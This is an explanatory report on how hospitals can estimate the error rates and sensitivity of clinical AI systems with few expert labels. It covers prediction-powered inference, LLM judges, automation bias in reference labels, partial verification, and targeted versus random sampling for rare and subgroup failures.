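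average expert label in the sample + λ × (average machine label overall − average machine label in the sample)

Suppose experts find errors in 22 of the 300 summaries (7.3%), and the judge flagged 10% of this sample but only 8% of all summaries. The sample then probably has a higher share of faulty summaries than the full set. With λ = 0.67, the estimate becomes 7.3% + 0.67 × (8% − 10%) = 6.0%. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary PPI estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the judge is biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the estimate from expert labels alone.

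The table shows the results of applying Chen and colleagues' formulas to the example, and adds the weighted sample of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged summaries. Each entry gives the standard error, followed by the number of randomly sampled expert labels that would give the same standard error on their own.

| Method, with 300 expert labels | Judge mistaken on 3% | Judge mistaken on 6% |
|---|---|---|
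| Expert labels alone | 1.4 points, 300 | 1.4 points, 300 |
| PPI | 1.0 points, 550 | 1.4 points, 280 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.9 points, 745 | 1.2 points, 425 |
| Weighted sample | 0.6 points, 1,420 | 1.1 points, 430 |

For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues show that no method can get more out of a large random sample and the judge's flags than tuned PPI. The hospital can do better only by improving the judge, collecting other information or changing how it chooses the sample. Checking more of the flagged summaries nearly doubles the value of the labels again with the better judge, but barely helps with the worse one.

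The 0.6 points in the last row is somewhat optimistic. Among 150 unflagged summaries, experts would find an average of 0.8 missed errors, and 44% of such samples would contain none. In those cases, the hospital would report an error rate of about 5.5% with a standard error of 0.3 points, because nothing in its sample would show that the judge misses errors.

PPI also requires the hospital to finish building the judge before drawing the sample. If developers adjust the judge's instructions until it agrees with the experts on these 300 summaries, the gap between the judge and the experts will be smaller in the sample than in the rest of the summaries. PPI corrects the judge to the experts' standard, so any mistakes the experts make remain in the estimate.

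### Sensitivity and false-positive rates

A detector's sensitivity is harder to estimate than an error rate because both the number of bleeds and the number the detector caught are uncertain. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend PPI to sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the AUC. Their estimate has the same form as tuned PPI:

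sensitivity from expert labels + ω × (sensitivity from machine labels on all cases − sensitivity from machine labels on the expert-checked cases)

The hospital with the brain-bleed detector has labels from 50,000 radiology reports. Two radiologists reread 1,000 random scans and find 50 bleeds. The detector caught 43 of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 86%. Judged by the report labels, its sensitivity is 84% on all the scans but 81% on those 1,000. The sample seems to contain unusually difficult bleeds, so the estimate should go up. If the weight ω is 0.7, the estimate becomes 86% + 0.7 × 3 points, or about 88%.

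Zou and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 labelled cases and 2,500 repetitions. The confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should, and better machine labels gave more precise estimates. Even random machine labels made the estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate somewhat more precise, though not those of the AUC. Random labels can help because the correction still uses the difference between the share of cases that the detector flags overall and the share it flags in the sample.

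The machine labels can come from the detector being tested, if it gives a probability for each scan. The expert labels keep the test from being circular. A detector that gives only a yes or no can't be used this way, because its sensitivity measured against its own answers is always 100%.

The researchers also add inverse-probability weights for samples that aren't random. These would suit a rare condition, for which the hospital might deliberately label more high-risk patients. If the hospital doesn't know each patient's chance of selection, it can estimate it, but the result then depends on how accurately it models who received a label. The paper tests the method in simulations and on wine-quality data, so its performance in clinical audits is still unknown.

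### LLM judges and very small samples

Hospitals also use judges to compare systems, such as two versions of a summariser. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems. Statistical tests on the judge's raw scores often found a difference that didn't exist.

Good agreement with human raters did not prevent this. For most agreement measures on rating scales, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. A likely explanation is that when a judge makes little random error, even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. With yes-or-no scores, a higher Cohen's κ reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The agreement figures for clinical judges in earlier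 sections are therefore not enough to justify using the judges' raw scores to choose between two similar systems.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common statistical tests. The corrected tests kept the rate of false findings close to the intended level across about 3.7 million simulated trials, as long as the human-labelled cases were a random sample. The software can draw that sample itself, which should discourage people from labelling whichever cases are convenient.

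It also changes how PPI chooses λ, because an estimate of the best λ from a handful of labels can be badly wrong. Even so, evalstats does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo cites earlier work in which PPI with very few labels was sometimes less accurate than using the human labels alone. Meeting the 15-label minimum shouldn't reassure a hospital looking for uncommon errors, because at an error rate of 6%, 15 summaries would contain about one faulty one.

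Arawjo also gives a rule for deciding whether to use a judge, based on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. Arawjo recommends a minimum of 0.4, at which the judge makes each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels alone. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to use. In the discharge-summary example, ρ² is 0.61 for the judge that is wrong on 3% of summaries and 0.30 for the one that is wrong on 6%. By this rule, the hospital should improve the second judge before relying on it, although tuned PPI would still make 300 labels as informative as 425.

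### Results on clinical data

Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, come closest to measuring what these methods could save in clinical monitoring. The researchers work at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Their method, AM-PPI, combines PPI with deliberate selection of cases, and can use several machine labellers that differ in cost and accuracy. For each case, it chooses which labellers to run, sets the chance of requesting an expert label, and combines the results:

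estimate for one case = λ*f* + (*y* − λ*f*) × ξ/π

Here π is the chance that an expert checks the case, and ξ is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. Unchecked cases contribute only the weighted machine label. A checked case also contributes a correction, multiplied by 1/π to account for similar cases that nobody checked. The final estimate is the average over all cases. The method is more likely to send a case to an expert when it predicts a larger error in the machine label.

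Brawand and colleagues compared AM-PPI with *active statistical inference*, which also selects cases deliberately but uses only one machine labeller. They tried three healthcare tasks:

| Task | Source of the right answers | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Check AI summaries of patients' laboratory results on admission | Errors that the researchers inserted | About 10% at the budget where the two single-labeller methods were equal |
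| Estimate how common an underactive thyroid is | Existing diagnoses | Up to about 40% at the lowest budget, about 20% at the highest |
| Check statements in narratives of hospital stays | Clinicians' verdicts | About 15% at the lowest budgets, almost none at high ones |

The width of a confidence interval usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a method that gives a 10% narrower interval needs about 19% fewer labels to reach the same precision. A 15% narrower interval corresponds to about 28% fewer labels, and a 40% narrower one to about 64% fewer. These reductions are relative to a method that is already efficient. The reduction relative to using expert labels alone should be larger, but the paper doesn't report it.

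The test on statements about hospital stays is the most relevant to discharge summaries. It used 13,070 statements, some written by AI and some by people, that clinicians had checked against patients' records. The machine labellers used details such as a statement's length, its position in the narrative and the length of the patient's stay, but not the statement's text. A language model given both the statement and the record could probably do much better, so this test may understate what the method could save.

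The method also needs a fully labelled starting set to learn where the machine labels are likely to be wrong. The experiments' budgets don't include those labels. A hospital that already has a suitable set can use it, but one that has to create a set could spend much of its 100 hours before monitoring begins. Like the active-learning tests on existing labels, the experiments also didn't measure how long experts spend on the selected cases.

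Drift can make the starting set out of date. If a new type of patient record confuses the machine labellers, the method may send experts to the wrong cases. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every case still has a known chance of selection, but the confidence interval widens. Brawand and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated method can send experts too few cases from some groups of patients, and so hide a decline in those groups. They recommend checking calibration separately for each group, which takes more labels.

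## Whether cheap labels are independent of the AI they check

Prediction-powered inference removes a machine labeller's bias only if the expert labels used for the correction are independent of the AI. If the experts saw the AI's answer first, their labels may repeat its mistakes. Labels taken from reports, clicks and signed notes carry the same risk, because clinicians were often using the AI when they produced them.

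A radiologist's signed report looks like good evidence of whether a detector was right, because she is responsible for the result and can overrule the detector. This is a reasonable case for reusing clinical records, but critics reply that the AI helped to produce that evidence. A clinician may adopt the AI's answer, or an expert may anchor on a machine-made draft label. Treatment prompted by a prediction may change the outcome, and a language model judge may share the errors of the model it grades.

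### How a missed bleed disappears from the records

Suppose 100 patients have a brain bleed and the detector misses 10 of them. Radiologists confirm the 90 it flagged. They also read the other 10 scans, but the detector has labeled each one "clear", and they catch only six of the bleeds. The records contain 96 bleeds, of which the detector found 90, so its sensitivity appears to be 90 / 96 = 93.8% when it is actually 90%.

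In general, if *s* is the true sensitivity and *c* is the share of the detector's misses that radiologists catch,

apparent sensitivity = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*)

The less carefully radiologists check the "clear" scans, the better the detector looks. At *c* = 0, it appears to be perfect.

This can also hide a decline. Suppose a new scanner lowers the detector's sensitivity to 80%, while radiologists who have come to trust it now catch only 30% of its misses. The sensitivity calculated from the records is 80 / 86 = 93.0%, so a ten-point fall looks like less than one point. This is plausible because, according to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and stop looking for evidence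 against it, is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

Radiologists might have missed some of the four unreported bleeds even without the AI, because some scans are hard for everyone. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, residents missed 12 bleeds on emergency CT scans, and the software flagged only six of those. If the radiologists in the example would have caught nine of the 10 bleeds without the AI, the records would have shown 90 / 99 = 90.9%. The display of "clear" results would then account for 2.8 percentage points of the overstatement, and scans that are hard for both the AI and radiologists would account for the other 0.9.

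### What wrong answers do to clinicians' judgements

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 US clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, and the clinicians decided which to treat. They did the first three cases without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software withheld predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the predictions marked for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong.

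| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments omitted | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the AI had withheld it | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points. A hospital that had used these treatment decisions as labels would have recorded many of the AI's errors as correct.

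*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced much larger numbers. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm because part of each reflects the help from correct suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns that the evidence of harm generally comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

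Human reviewers can also endorse an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half the scans. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely flagged spots without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both times. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so an order for another scan is weak evidence that the alarm was right.

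The experiment did not test false "clear" results, which matter most for the 93.8% example. But many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity and worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

### Better care and worse labels

An AI's help can make clinicians more accurate while making their answers less useful for checking the AI. In a lung pathology trial, for example, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without their AI, four weeks apart and in random order. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it, a large benefit to patients if it carries over to practice.

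The AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (15 cases, each read by eight pathologists). The final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of the 120, so an auditor who used the assisted diagnoses as the reference standard would have found only 27 of the AI's errors. The pathologists also rejected several hundred correct answers, which would have raised the AI's apparent error rate to about 7%, compared with a true rate of 2.3%. The auditor would have spent most of the follow-up time on readings in which the AI was right.

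Automation bias explains only a small part of this agreement. In 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist's unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. The AI's developers ran the trial, and it had only 15 difficult cases, but the result is a reason for caution about the mammography figures, because much of the agreement with a wrong AI may come from cases that are hard for both the doctor and the AI.

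Agreement between the pathologists rose too, from a κ of 0.55 to 0.76. Part of this agreement came from showing them all the same AI output, so it is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable than agreement between readers usually is in an audit. Adding more readers who have seen the AI's answer therefore doesn't make the reference standard independent of the AI.

However, clinicians don't always defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a human or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Radiologists may be more suspicious of software than of colleagues, at least in a test set with more cancers than they would normally see. Overall accuracy was still lower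 with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

### Anchoring on a draft label

An expert who corrects a machine-made draft can be influenced by it without accepting it outright. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 10 / 20 = 0.5.

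In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI improved their performance overall and influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. Wrong advice overturned initially correct answers at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

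An expert who moves halfway towards the AI's answer during an audit halves the AI's apparent error, even though the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved, on average, 54% of the way from their first answers towards an AI's advice. If their first answers were right, an AI that was 20 points out would have appeared to be about 9 points out when judged against their revised answers.

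The diabetic retinopathy pipeline described earlier always starts from an AI draft, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rate at which doctors confirm false lesions still needs study.

*Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction* (Cha, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that information from a model can improve expert labels. In the study, 127 doctors, none of them radiology specialists, labelled chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, or as oedema or pneumonia. In each of four rounds, they studied seven images from the model's training set for 12 seconds each, then labelled 30 new images to retrain the model. About half the doctors saw the training images with their correct labels, and the rest saw them without labels.

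By the fourth round, the doctors who had seen the labels were significantly more accurate (p = 0.0036 for the first task and 0.0002 for the second). Models trained on these doctors' own labels were also better. When Cha replaced the doctors with simulated labellers, the labellers improved but the models trained on their labels did not.

This is good evidence for giving labellers a short lesson before they start. It doesn't show that experts can safely see the AI's answer to a case while labelling it, because the doctors never did. They saw old examples with reference labels, which can teach them what to look for without suggesting an answer to the next case. The X-rays came from two public collections labelled mostly by software that reads radiology reports. If Cha used those labels, some of the improvement may reflect doctors learning to label as the software does.

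### When a prediction changes what happens next

Outcomes such as death or a positive blood culture aren't subject to anchoring, as opinions are, but they can still depend on the AI because its predictions can change treatment. In the earlier sepsis example, successful treatment can make a correct alarm look false. Challen and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a wrong prediction looks correct. An AI predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, and doctors therefore give them palliative rather than curative treatment.

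Suppose the AI marks 100 patients as likely to die within a year, and 60 of them would die even with curative treatment. Doctors respond by switching some of the other 40 to palliative care, and 10 of those patients die as a result. The records now show 70 deaths, so the prediction looks right 70% of the time instead of 60%. If developers retrain the AI on those records, it will learn that such patients die even more often. Challen and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical case, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Paying experts to reread the records wouldn't help, because the records are correct that all 70 patients died.

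The AI's prediction can also affect which patients get the test that would reveal an error. In *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, Li and Wang (2026) looked for this problem, called *partial verification*, and other weaknesses in studies of thyroid AI. Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 thyroid cancers and all 90 patients have a biopsy. If only two of the 10 patients it missed have a biopsy for some other reason, the AI's sensitivity appears to be 90/92, or 98%, instead of 90%.

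Acting on an AI's output can change the outcome later used to check it. This is a much bigger problem for risk scores, which exist to prompt treatment, than for bleed detectors, because a bleed is already on the scan before anyone acts.

### Judges that share a model's errors

A language model judge and the model it grades may have learned the same mistake. If both learned an outdated drug dose, the judge will pass summaries that contain it. This problem differs from the self-preference described earlier, because a judge that is neutral about style can still have learned the same factual error.

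Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution and takes almost no expert time, but it may offer limited protection. Different companies train their models on overlapping text, so their models can make the same errors. There is little direct evidence on how often clinical judges share errors with the models they check.

A hospital could measure the overlap by having two summarisers, one from the judge's model family and one from another, write up the same patients, with experts checking a random sample of both sets of summaries. If the judge misses 10% of the serious errors from the other family's summariser but 30% of those from its own family's, shared errors are a likely explanation. The two summarisers would need to make similar types of error, since some types are harder for any judge to spot.

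### Remedies and their cost in expert time

Explaining the AI's answer is a weak remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm from biased AI recommendations. According to Sánchez, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has made a judgement is more promising.

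The software can record the radiologist's first opinion by hiding the detector's result until she has clicked "bleed" or "no bleed". At three seconds a click, this would take about 42 hours a year for all 50,000 scans, or about four hours for a random 5,000. Her first answer serves as the label, and she can still change her report after seeing the AI's result. Comparing her two answers also shows how much the AI influenced her. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used this design in radiography. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students).

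The main drawback of hiding the detector's result is delay. Some detectors move scans with suspected bleeds to the front of the reading queue, and a radiologist who sees a scan jump the queue can guess what the detector found. The scans selected for hidden results therefore have to keep their normal place in the queue.

**Blind reading of a random sample.** If two readers who were blind to the AI's answers each read 1,000 random scans, prediction-powered inference could use their readings to correct the report labels, even if the AI had influenced those labels. This would take all of the hospital's 100 hours. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) used a random sample of scans from 44 UK hospitals to evaluate a bleed detector already in use, so drawing such a sample is practical.

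The readers should not see the original report either. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes, inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI or a human.

Blinding readers to the AI's answer won't remove errors they would make anyway. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was wrong on 120 readings. Pathologists were right on 26 of these when they saw its answer, and on at most 39 without AI. For hard cases, the hospital needs both blind readers and better evidence, such as a specialist panel, a later scan or further tests on the tissue.

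A hospital can run the detector on every scan but withhold its result from the radiologist on a random 10%. Her report on those scans is then a label that the AI didn't influence, and it takes no extra expert time. The patients in that 10% lose the benefit of a second check, but the hospital can reduce this harm by revealing the result as soon as she signs the report.

The hospital also has to tell radiologists when the result is missing, since a scan without an alarm otherwise looks like one the detector cleared. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians who were told a result had been withheld omitted more needed treatments than they did without AI, even though they had confirmed that they understood what withholding meant. The increase was 13 points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference.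 Telling radiologists that the result was withheld at random might have less effect, because it gives no hint about the case.

In breast screening, cancers that appear between screening rounds provide a later, independent check because they reveal what the radiologist and the AI both missed. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. These later cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. If radiologists had been accepting many false "normal" results that they would otherwise have corrected, the rate with AI support should have been higher. Counting these cancers takes no extra reading time, but the results arrive late. Bleeds are harder to follow up this way, because a small one may heal without another scan and a new one may appear after the first scan.

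### An experiment in routine use

Most of the experiments above used selected cases, and readers knew they were taking part in a study. To measure the bias in daily work, several hospitals could randomise ordinary head CT scans into two groups. Radiologists would see the detector's result before reporting in one group and immediately after signing a first report in the other. The main measure would be the number of bleeds that the detector missed but radiologists mentioned in their first report.

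Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of detector misses, so researchers can measure the effect of the display without finding every bleed. Suppose the example hospital puts 25,000 scans in each group. Each group has about 1,250 bleeds, of which the detector misses 125. If radiologists catch 60% of those misses when they see a "clear" result first and 90% when they don't, they will catch about 75 in one group and 113 in the other. The difference of 38 has a standard error of about 14, so one hospital could probably detect an effect this large in a year. Several hospitals would be better, because the effect seems to depend on radiologists' experience.

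A blinded panel would have to confirm the roughly 190 bleeds, since radiologists may also report bleeds that aren't there. Mixing in an equal number of other scans would stop the panel from guessing why it had received them. Two readers at three minutes a scan would need 38 hours in total. If the two counts were nearly equal, hospitals could use routine reports with little concern that the display had biased them. Counts of 75 and 113 would mean that radiologists who saw the AI's answer missed a third of the errors their reports would otherwise have revealed.

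## Whether a small sample reveals rare errors

Expert labels made independently of the AI may still be too few to show where it fails. Some people favour random samples because they give an unbiased accuracy figure. Others favour targeted review, arguing that random samples rarely contain the dangerous cases and that experts should look where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Dolin and colleagues, who argue for tests with known error rates, also suggest labelling the kinds of case where the model is least certain, because it often does badly on them.

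Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, show how rare clinically important errors can be. Commercial software compared 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with the radiologists' signed reports and found a possible discrepancy in 5,289. A radiologist employed by the vendor checked these in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and sent 47 back to the hospitals. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses, mostly lung nodules. A random sample of 400 X-rays from this set would contain none of the 35 more than half the time. These were radiologists' errors, but a sample of that size would miss equally rare AI errors just as often.

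### What 400 random scans can show

The 400 random scans that two radiologists can read in 40 hours will include about 20 bleeds. If the detector catches 18 of the 20, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. The other 380 scans help to estimate the false-alarm rate but not sensitivity. A group that makes up 5% of patients would contribute about one bleed, so the measured sensitivity for that group would be either 0% or 100%.

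The number of bleeds an audit needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *w*²

where *s* is the expected sensitivity and *w* is the acceptable margin of error on either side. Pettet and colleagues planned their audit of a deployed bleed detector this way. For an expected sensitivity of 85% and a margin of seven points, they needed 100 bleeds. They expected 8% of scans to show one and aimed for about 1,400 scans to leave some room. The final sample of 1,315 scans contained 112 bleeds, of which the detector had found 96, or 85.7% (interval 77.8% to 91.6%).

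Only 5% of the example hospital's scans show bleeds, so it would need 2,000 scans to find 100 bleeds, and two readers would take 200 hours to read those scans. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within three percentage points would require 384 bleeds, or nearly 770 hours of reading.

If the hospital suspects that the AI makes more errors in a particular group of patients, it should sample within that group. A group with 5% of the patients has about 2,500 scans a year, and reading 2,000 of them would yield 100 bleeds. A random sample of the whole hospital would need 40,000 scans to include as many bleeds from that group.

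### Searching the disputed scans

The example hospital's detector labels about 46,000 scans clear, but 250 of them show bleeds it missed. Suppose a second model, such as the Ensemble Monitoring Model, disagrees with the detector on 1,000 of these scans, and those 1,000 contain 200 of the missed bleeds. Two radiologists who reread 200 of the disputed scans will find about 40 missed bleeds in 20 hours. If they instead reread 200 scans chosen at random from all those labeled clear, they will find about one.

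The other 50 missed bleeds are among the 45,000 scans that nobody disputed. If the radiologists label 200 of those scans, they have an 80% chance of finding none of the missed bleeds.

The *rule of three* gives the answer. If a share *p* of the undisputed scans contains a missed bleed, the chance of finding none in *n* random scans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with finding none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

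(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 200 scans the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, and 1.5% of 45,000 is 675 missed bleeds. On this evidence, the detector's sensitivity could be as low as 2,250 / (2,250 + 200 + 675) = 72%, even though it is really 90%.

Drug-safety researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, so if a group of 20 patients has no events, the upper limit on its event rate is about 15%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. Similarly, if the radiologists overlook faint bleeds, finding none in 200 scans is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

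The hospital must therefore choose between finding errors and limiting how many could remain. Each row of the table uses 400 labels and 40 hours.

| Disputed scans labelled | Undisputed scans labelled | Missed bleeds found, on average | Most undisputed misses possible if experts find none there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 80 | No limit |
| 300 | 100 | 60 | 1,350 |
| 200 | 200 | 40 | 675 |
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 450 |
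| 0 | 400 | Fewer than 1 | 338 |

Targeted labels find errors efficiently, but they can't rule out errors elsewhere. Even after experts label 400 undisputed scans, the upper limit on errors among such scans is nearly seven times the true number. The example also favors targeting, because the second model disputes 80% of the detector's misses. In the Stanford test of the Ensemble Monitoring Model, the strict warnings would have covered fewer than one in five misses.

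### Studies that reviewed only disagreements

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on 3,902 scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. Two radiologists had already read each scan in routine care, without the AI. Both radiologists and all three detectors found no bleed in 3,517 scans, and the researchers accepted those as clear. They reviewed the other 385 and confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed. The best detector, Aidoc, found 159 of the 176 (90.3%), while the other two found 61% and 64%.

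Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that all five readings may have missed some subtle bleeds, which they say could slightly inflate specificity and the negative predictive value (the share of "clear" results that are correct). The effect on sensitivity could be larger. If 0.5% of the 3,517 unanimously negative scans, or 18 scans, showed a bleed, Aidoc's sensitivity would fall to 159/194, or 82%, while its specificity would hardly change. Rereading a random 600 of those scans and finding no bleeds would have ruled out a miss rate much above 0.5%. The ranking of the three detectors is less likely to be affected, because a bleed that all of them missed lowers the sensitivity of all three.

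*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues, 2021) compared the AI tool Aidoc with the original radiology reports for 4,946 scans from 18 German hospitals. Neuroradiologists reviewed only the 162 scans on which the two disagreed. At three minutes a scan, this would take about eight hours, compared with 247 hours for the full set. They confirmed 62 bleeds, of which the AI had missed 33 and the reports had missed 29. The researchers say this design can't measure diagnostic accuracy.

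The overlap between the AI and the reports allows a rough estimate of how many bleeds both missed. The AI found 205 of the 238 bleeds that the reports mentioned, or 86%. If it also found 86% of the bleeds that the reports missed, then the 29 it found were out of about 34, and both missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because both are more likely to miss faint bleeds.

The yield of targeted review also varies with the finding. At one NHS trust, an AI flagged discrepancies between images and reports, and two radiologists checked them. According to *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, 46% of the flags for emphysema were real misses, compared with 9% for lung nodules and 6% for rib fractures. A radiologist there would have to check about two flags to find one case of missed emphysema, but 18 to find one missed fracture.

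### Failures hidden in an average

An audit can estimate overall sensitivity well and still overlook a type of bleed that the detector often misses. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that the commercial detector Viz.ai ICH had an overall sensitivity of 85%. In a random subset of cases, it found 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue, 79% of subarachnoid bleeds (those in the space around the brain) and only 44% of bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles.

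The figure for ventricles may be specific to that product or that subset. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, reports an average for commercial systems of 88% for ventricular bleeds and 90% overall. The weakness on subarachnoid bleeds is more consistent. Their average in the meta-analysis is 84%, and nine of the 16 bleeds missed in Pettet and colleagues' audit were subarachnoid. The auditors described eight of those nine as small or tiny.

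Small audits often report that they found no differences between groups, which is weak evidence that none exist. Pettet and colleagues found no link between wrong results and age or sex, but 69 of the 85 wrong results were false alarms, and the other 16 were too few to show whether the detector misses more bleeds in older patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports "no relevant differences" for scans with artefacts, old brain damage or poor positioning, from 435 scans with about 45 bleeds. If a fifth of those bleeds were on scans with artefacts, the comparison would rest on nine cases. Detecting eight of the nine would give a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 56% to 98%.

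### Searching for groups that nobody has named

Comparing groups by age, sex or type of bleed works only if someone has thought of the right group and recorded it. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a method that looks for groups automatically. They applied it to a research model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays:

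1. A general-purpose image model, trained on ordinary pictures, turns each X-ray into a numerical description.
2. A clustering algorithm groups X-rays that have similar descriptions and similar scores from the heart model.
3. Researchers use labels to measure the heart model's accuracy in each group.
4. They compare each group with recorded information, such as age, weight and the angle of the X-ray, to work out what its members share.

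The heart model's overall sensitivity was 47%. It ranged from 39% to 60% across 17 recorded groups, and from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups that the algorithm found. The group with 10% sensitivity contained an unusually large share of heavy men. An ordinary audit would not have revealed the problem, because sensitivity was 48% for men and 47% for patients with a body mass index above 40.

The method itself produces part of the wider range, because the algorithm groups images partly by the heart model's own score. The group with 98% sensitivity consisted largely of high-scoring images. The model called nearly all of them positive, so its specificity there was 2%. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, differed significantly from its value in the rest of the data only in that group. Still, low sensitivity in a group is a practical problem for the patients in it, however the group was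 formed.

Bissoto and colleagues also planted two artefacts in the X-rays, and the algorithm separated all four combinations. In the real data, one poorly performing group contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain may be due to chance. The recorded information did not explain several other groups, so an expert would have to look at the images to find an explanation.

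Grouping the images needed no labels, but measuring performance in each group used 22,281 labelled images. Even then, the interval for the group with 10% sensitivity ran from about 0% to 20%. If the example hospital sorted its scans into 15 equal groups and labelled 400 at random, each group would contain one or two labelled bleeds. It would be better to start with labels from radiology reports, which would give each group about 160 bleeds. Experts could then label scans from only the groups where the model appears to perform worst.

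That confirmation matters because a search will turn up bad-looking groups by chance. Dolin and colleagues describe the task as finding the group G with the largest fall in performance,

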